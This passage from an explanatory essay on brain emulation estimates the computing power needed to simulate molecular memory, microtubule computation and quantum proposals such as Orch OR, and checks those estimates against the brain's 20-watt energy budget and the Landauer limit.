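FLOPS = neurons × accesses per second × operations per access

An access means reading or changing one stored item. With a generous 1,000 operations for each, the million-bit memory needs:

| How often each neuron uses its memory | Accesses per second per neuron | FLOPS for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Once a second | 1 | 10^14 |
| At every incoming spike | 10^5 | 10^19 |
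| Every bit, ten times a second | 10^7 | 10^21 |

The middle row is for a neuron with 10^4 synapses, each receiving ten spikes a second, and requires 1% of the computing power of the electrical model. An RNA computer like Akhlaghpour's would need the same amount if it made 100,000 cuts and joins a second in every neuron. The last row requires as much computing power as the electrical model, but it is hard to see how a cell could work that fast. If each enzyme read 50 bases a second, a neuron would need 100,000 enzymes reading without a break.

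Molecular memories would mainly make scanning harder. Ordinary electron microscopy shows the shapes of cells but not the sequence of an RNA strand or the tags on DNA. A scan would have to read these in every neuron and record which cell they came from. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes a brain chemically before cooling it, probably keeps nucleic acids and proteins in place, so the molecules should still be there to read.

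An emulation would have to simulate single molecules only if their arrangement affected behaviour in a way that no short list of stored states could capture. It would need the molecules' positions if experimenters prepared two neurons with the same stored sequences and the same number of molecules in each state in every small region, and the neurons still behaved differently depending on which molecules had been next to each other. The difference would have to exceed random noise, and the arrangement would have to change quickly, since the emulation could store a slowly changing one as extra bits. Such a finding would justify particle-based simulation, at around 4×10^30 FLOPS for a whole brain, but not simulating every atom.

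The sea slug experiment, by contrast, suggests that the memory doesn't depend on how the molecules are arranged. Bédécarrats and colleagues ground up the donors' nervous systems and pooled RNA from several animals, which destroyed any arrangement the molecules had, but the RNA still sensitized the recipients.

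## Microtubule computation, quantum proposals and the brain's energy supply

Some researchers think neurons contain a second, much faster computer in their microtubules, the stiff hollow tubes that help a cell keep its shape. By one estimate, a brain's microtubules can perform 10^28 FLOPS, 10 million times the corrected electrical estimate. Another proposal is that they are quantum computers, which no ordinary computer of realistic size could simulate.

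### Tubulin as a switch

A microtubule is about 24 nanometres wide. Its wall consists of 13 parallel filaments of the protein tubulin, which comes in pairs, or dimers, about 8 nanometres long. A dimer can change shape, electrons can hop between places inside it, and its charged tails can move. If these changes affected neighbouring dimers, a microtubule could in principle process information.

Tuszynski (2006) counted such states and arrived at about 100 kilobytes per microtubule and one gigabyte per neuron. With 10 billion neurons and states that change about once a nanosecond, this gives:

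10^10 neurons × 10^9 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 changes per second

Tuszynski gives this as 10^28 FLOPS and calls the figure conservative. But it counts how often bytes change, and a random change in a byte is not an arithmetic operation. Even if each change took only one operation to simulate, LineShine would need almost 120 years to simulate one second.

On this estimate, each neuron has more than a third of LineShine's computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom object that a large brain would then seem unnecessary, especially since neurons use so much energy. Other kinds of cell also have microtubules, so by the same reasoning a liver would be a powerful computer.

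It is also unclear how the switches would receive a neuron's signals. According to *Tubulin tail solitons*, turning the electric dipoles in Tuszynski's model would take a field of 10^6 to 10^7 volts per metre, but the field inside a neuron is only about 1 to 10 volts per metre.

### The Penrose-Hameroff proposal

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding involves something no computer program can do. In the 1990s, he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* that this happens in microtubules. Their theory is usually called Orch OR.

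It starts from superposition, in which a quantum object is in a combination of two states. Orch OR says that a tubulin dimer can be in a superposition of two shapes. The shapes put the dimer's mass in slightly different places, so each bends space-time slightly differently. Penrose proposes that such a superposition is unstable and collapses into one of its states after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. More tubulin means a larger E and a faster collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give 500 milliseconds for a billion tubulins, or about 1,000 neurons if a tenth of their tubulin takes part. In the theory, consciousness consists of a sequence of these collapses, and no program could compute their outcomes.

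Hagan and colleagues cite general anaesthetics as evidence that quantum effects matter, because these drugs disturb weak quantum forces in oily pockets inside brain proteins. This does little to support Orch OR, because all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, whereas Orch OR needs superpositions that last long enough to affect a neuron.

### How long a superposition could last

The force on a nearby ion depends on which state the tubulin is in. The ion's motion soon carries a record of that state, and the tubulin then behaves as if it were in one state or the other. Physicists call this process decoherence.

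Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast it would happen in a brain. About a million sodium ions enter an axon when it fires, so a superposition of firing and not firing would put a million ions on both sides of the membrane. Collisions would destroy it in about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling disturbance with about 1,000 elementary charges, in two places at once. Its superposition lasts for about

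τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (N g q² s)

where a is the distance to the nearest ion, m is the ion's mass, kT is the thermal energy, N is the number of charges in the kink, g is the constant in Coulomb's law, q is the elementary charge, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. The result is about 10^-13 seconds, whereas speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

Hagan and colleagues replied in 2002. They agree that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but point out that Orch OR has no travelling kinks. It needs atomic nuclei to be displaced only by about their own width, a few femtometres (10^-15 metres), while Tegmark used 24 nanometres. They also treat tubulin as a dipole instead of a bare charge, and account for water weakening electric forces. With these changes, they calculate that a superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They argue that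 ordered water and a gel of the protein actin could shield bundles of microtubules and extend this to 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds. The gel would then liquefy to let the microtubules communicate with the rest of the cell.

They are right that Tegmark analysed a different model, but the separation in theirs is so small that it is hard to see how a cell could distinguish the two shapes. Heat moves the atoms in a protein by distances tens of thousands of times larger. If the shapes differed by a tenth of a nanometre, enough to matter chemically, the unshielded estimate would fall to around a nanosecond. The calculation also uses the dipole of a single tubulin, but a collapse after half a second requires a billion tubulins in one superposition, and a disturbance to any one of them could destroy it.

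Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experiments show. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a general law. It matters less at body temperature because the temperature dependence comes from Tegmark's assumption that the ion's position is as certain as quantum mechanics allows, which favours long-lived superpositions.

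Pinguelli Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, conclude that decoherence rules out Orch OR but not every quantum theory of the brain. They also dispute parts of the reply to Tegmark. Georgiev, in *Revisiting the microtubule based quantum models of mind*, argues that GTP, the fuel molecule bound to tubulin, can't supply the energy needed to maintain superpositions in stable microtubules.

In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025) model the inside of a microtubule as a cavity that traps electromagnetic waves, and get a time between these extremes, about 10^-6 seconds. They propose testing this with spectroscopy, but even a confirmed microsecond would be only about a thousandth of the length of a spike. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) adds that nobody understands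 well how quantum effects in microtubules would lead to large-scale brain function.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite Koch and Hepp's *Quantum mechanics in the brain* (2006) for the point that neurons have many classical ways to compute and that no known brain phenomenon seems to require quantum computation.

### What an emulation would need if Orch OR were true

An ordinary computer generally needs 2^n numbers to describe the full state of n quantum bits, or qubits. At 16 bytes per number, all the world's digital storage in 2025 could hold the state of about 70 qubits. There are shortcuts for some quantum systems, but probably not for one that does useful quantum computation.

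Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the brain has 10^16 microtubules. At one qubit each, an emulation would need a 10^16-qubit quantum computer, or 10^11 connected machines with 130,000 qubits each if every neuron computes separately. Their own inputs give far fewer. They assume 7.1 microtubules per square micrometre, an average length of 769 micrometres, and neurons that fill a thirtieth of a 1.4-litre brain:

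7.1 × (1.4×10^15 / 30) / 769 ≈ 4×10^11 microtubules

That is only about four per neuron, and an ordinary computer can easily simulate four qubits. But one qubit per microtubule doesn't match Orch OR, in which each tubulin can be in a superposition. A single half-second event would then involve a billion qubits.

Even a quantum computer that large would not be enough if Penrose is right that the collapses are not computable. An ordinary computer can in principle calculate anything a quantum computer can, only much more slowly, so no program could then reproduce the collapses on either machine. The emulation would need hardware in which the same gravitational collapse takes place. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a clear example of a mental ability beyond any computer would rule out ordinary emulation, but they know of no evidence for one.

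They also say that the scanning methods proposed so far wouldn't work if the brain used quantum computation. This may not be a serious problem, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped for a time. Superpositions that last half a second probably wouldn't survive such an interruption, so they are unlikely to hold a person's memories or personality. An emulation could start without the original superpositions, although it would still have to produce new ones.

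### What 20 watts can pay for

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and this limits every claim about molecular computation, whether quantum or classical. Cells pay for most of their work with ATP. Each molecule releases about 25 times the thermal energy kT, or 1.1×10^-19 joules at body temperature, so the brain can use at most

20 / (1.1×10^-19) ≈ 2×10^20 ATP molecules per second

The Landauer limit of kT ln 2, or about 3×10^-21 joules per erased bit, allows somewhat more steps. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, because erasing a bit merges two possible states into one and the surroundings must gain the disorder that the bit loses. The brain can therefore manage at most

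20 / (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits erased per second

Both figures are generous, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. The table shows how much power some proposed molecular mechanisms would need. The first row is for the molecular memory of a million bits per neuron, accessed once per incoming spike.

| Claim | Events per second | Power at one bit erased per event | Power at one ATP per event |
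|---|---|---|---|
| Million-bit molecular memory | 10^16 | 0.03 milliwatts | 1 milliwatt |
| Every protein changes state ten times a second | 4×10^22 | 120 watts | 4 kilowatts |
| Tuszynski's microtubules | 10^28 | 30 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |

The molecular memory easily fits the energy budget. Tuszynski's microtubules exceed it by a factor of more than a million, even at the Landauer limit. Tuszynski has since discussed the energy cost of erasing information in a talk, *What if the human brain IS a supercomputer?*

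The limit also improves the estimate for proteins. If the brain used all its ATP on its 4×10^21 proteins, each would get one ATP molecule every 20 seconds. Attaching a phosphate group uses one ATP, so the brain's kinases can't attach more than 2×10^20 phosphates a second. At 1,000 operations per reaction, simulating every reaction that uses ATP would take at most 2×10^23 FLOPS, compared with the 4×10^25 estimated earlier for ten changes per protein per second.

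### Computing and being simulated

Simulating a brain at the roadmap's 10^43 FLOPS would take more than 10^21 operations for every bit the brain can erase in the same time. This is consistent with the laws of physics, because the atoms in a brain move without anything having to calculate their positions.

Simulating a glass of water atom by atom would take more computing power than the roadmap's figure for a brain, even though the glass needs no power supply and computes nothing useful. A quarter of a litre contains about 2.5×10^25 atoms. At the usual 1,000 operations per atom per step and 10^15 steps per second, simulating them takes 2.5×10^43 FLOPS.

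The number of operations needed to simulate a system's physics is therefore a very poor measure of how much the system computes. A brain uses energy to make some events depend reliably on others. For example, whether a neuron spikes depends on its inputs. An emulation has to reproduce those relationships, but most of the 10^43 operations would go into simulating collisions between water molecules, whose details the brain cannot use.

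### How firm the limit is

Reversible computers are not subject to the Landauer limit because they never erase information. They keep enough of it to run each step backwards. For example, a reversible computer that multiplies two numbers can keep one of them along with the product, then recover the other by division.

Microtubules couldn't reach 10^28 useful steps a second even this way. Suppose that heat makes tubulin change state 10^28 times a second, forwards or backwards, without using any of the brain's energy, and that the brain uses all 20 watts to drive the changes forwards. If each forward step uses up energy E, forward steps are e^(E/kT) times as common as backward ones. With 20 watts, E can be only about a thousandth of kT, so forward steps would outnumber backward ones by only 0.1%. The net progress would be about 5×10^24 steps a second, which is far more than the number of erasures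 the Landauer limit allows but only a two-thousandth of Tuszynski's figure.

Known brain processes are far less efficient than that. According to Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, a cortical spike uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT to send roughly one bit. Reversible computing is also difficult for neurons because they are warm, rely on diffusion, and have to amplify signals above the noise. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes a claim that the brain is near the limit. If the brain is far from the limit, the number of erasures is well below 7×10^21 a second.

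Diffusion is another exception, because it uses no ATP. A calcium ion can diffuse through a dendritic spine and bind to proteins thousands of times without using any energy from the cell, but a simulation has to do arithmetic to follow it. The cell does use about one ATP to pump each ion out again, so even if pumping calcium took the brain's whole energy supply, only about 200,000 ions could enter each synapse per second. The emulation may need to track how many ions enter, but it can often use an average instead of following each ion's movements.

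Converting erased bits into FLOPS is the weakest step. An ordinary operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number and so erases at least eight bits. A computer with the brain's power and temperature could therefore do at most 9×10^20 such operations a second, or about 10^19 multiplications with current circuit designs. But the brain may not compute this way. If a dendrite's voltage settles into the solution of a complicated equation, a computer might need thousands of operations to reproduce a result that the dendrite reached by erasing only a few bits.

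Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in an old one, which doesn't work if the old bridge is made of steel. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 7×10^21 FLOPS, largely because several experts he consulted were confident of it. One of them, Paul Christiano, thought that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules for the equivalent of one floating-point operation, which would lower the figure to 2×10^19. But Carlsmith doesn't consider the limit certain, and finds the brain's wasteful hardware a more persuasive argument than Landauer's principle.

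Carlsmith was also asking the easier question of how much computing power the best possible software would need to do what a brain can do. An emulation has to reproduce how one particular brain does it, which could take more computing power. The electrical model with accurate channel noise already needs 10^22 FLOPS, slightly above the limit, because it updates every compartment 10,000 times a second even when nothing is happening there.
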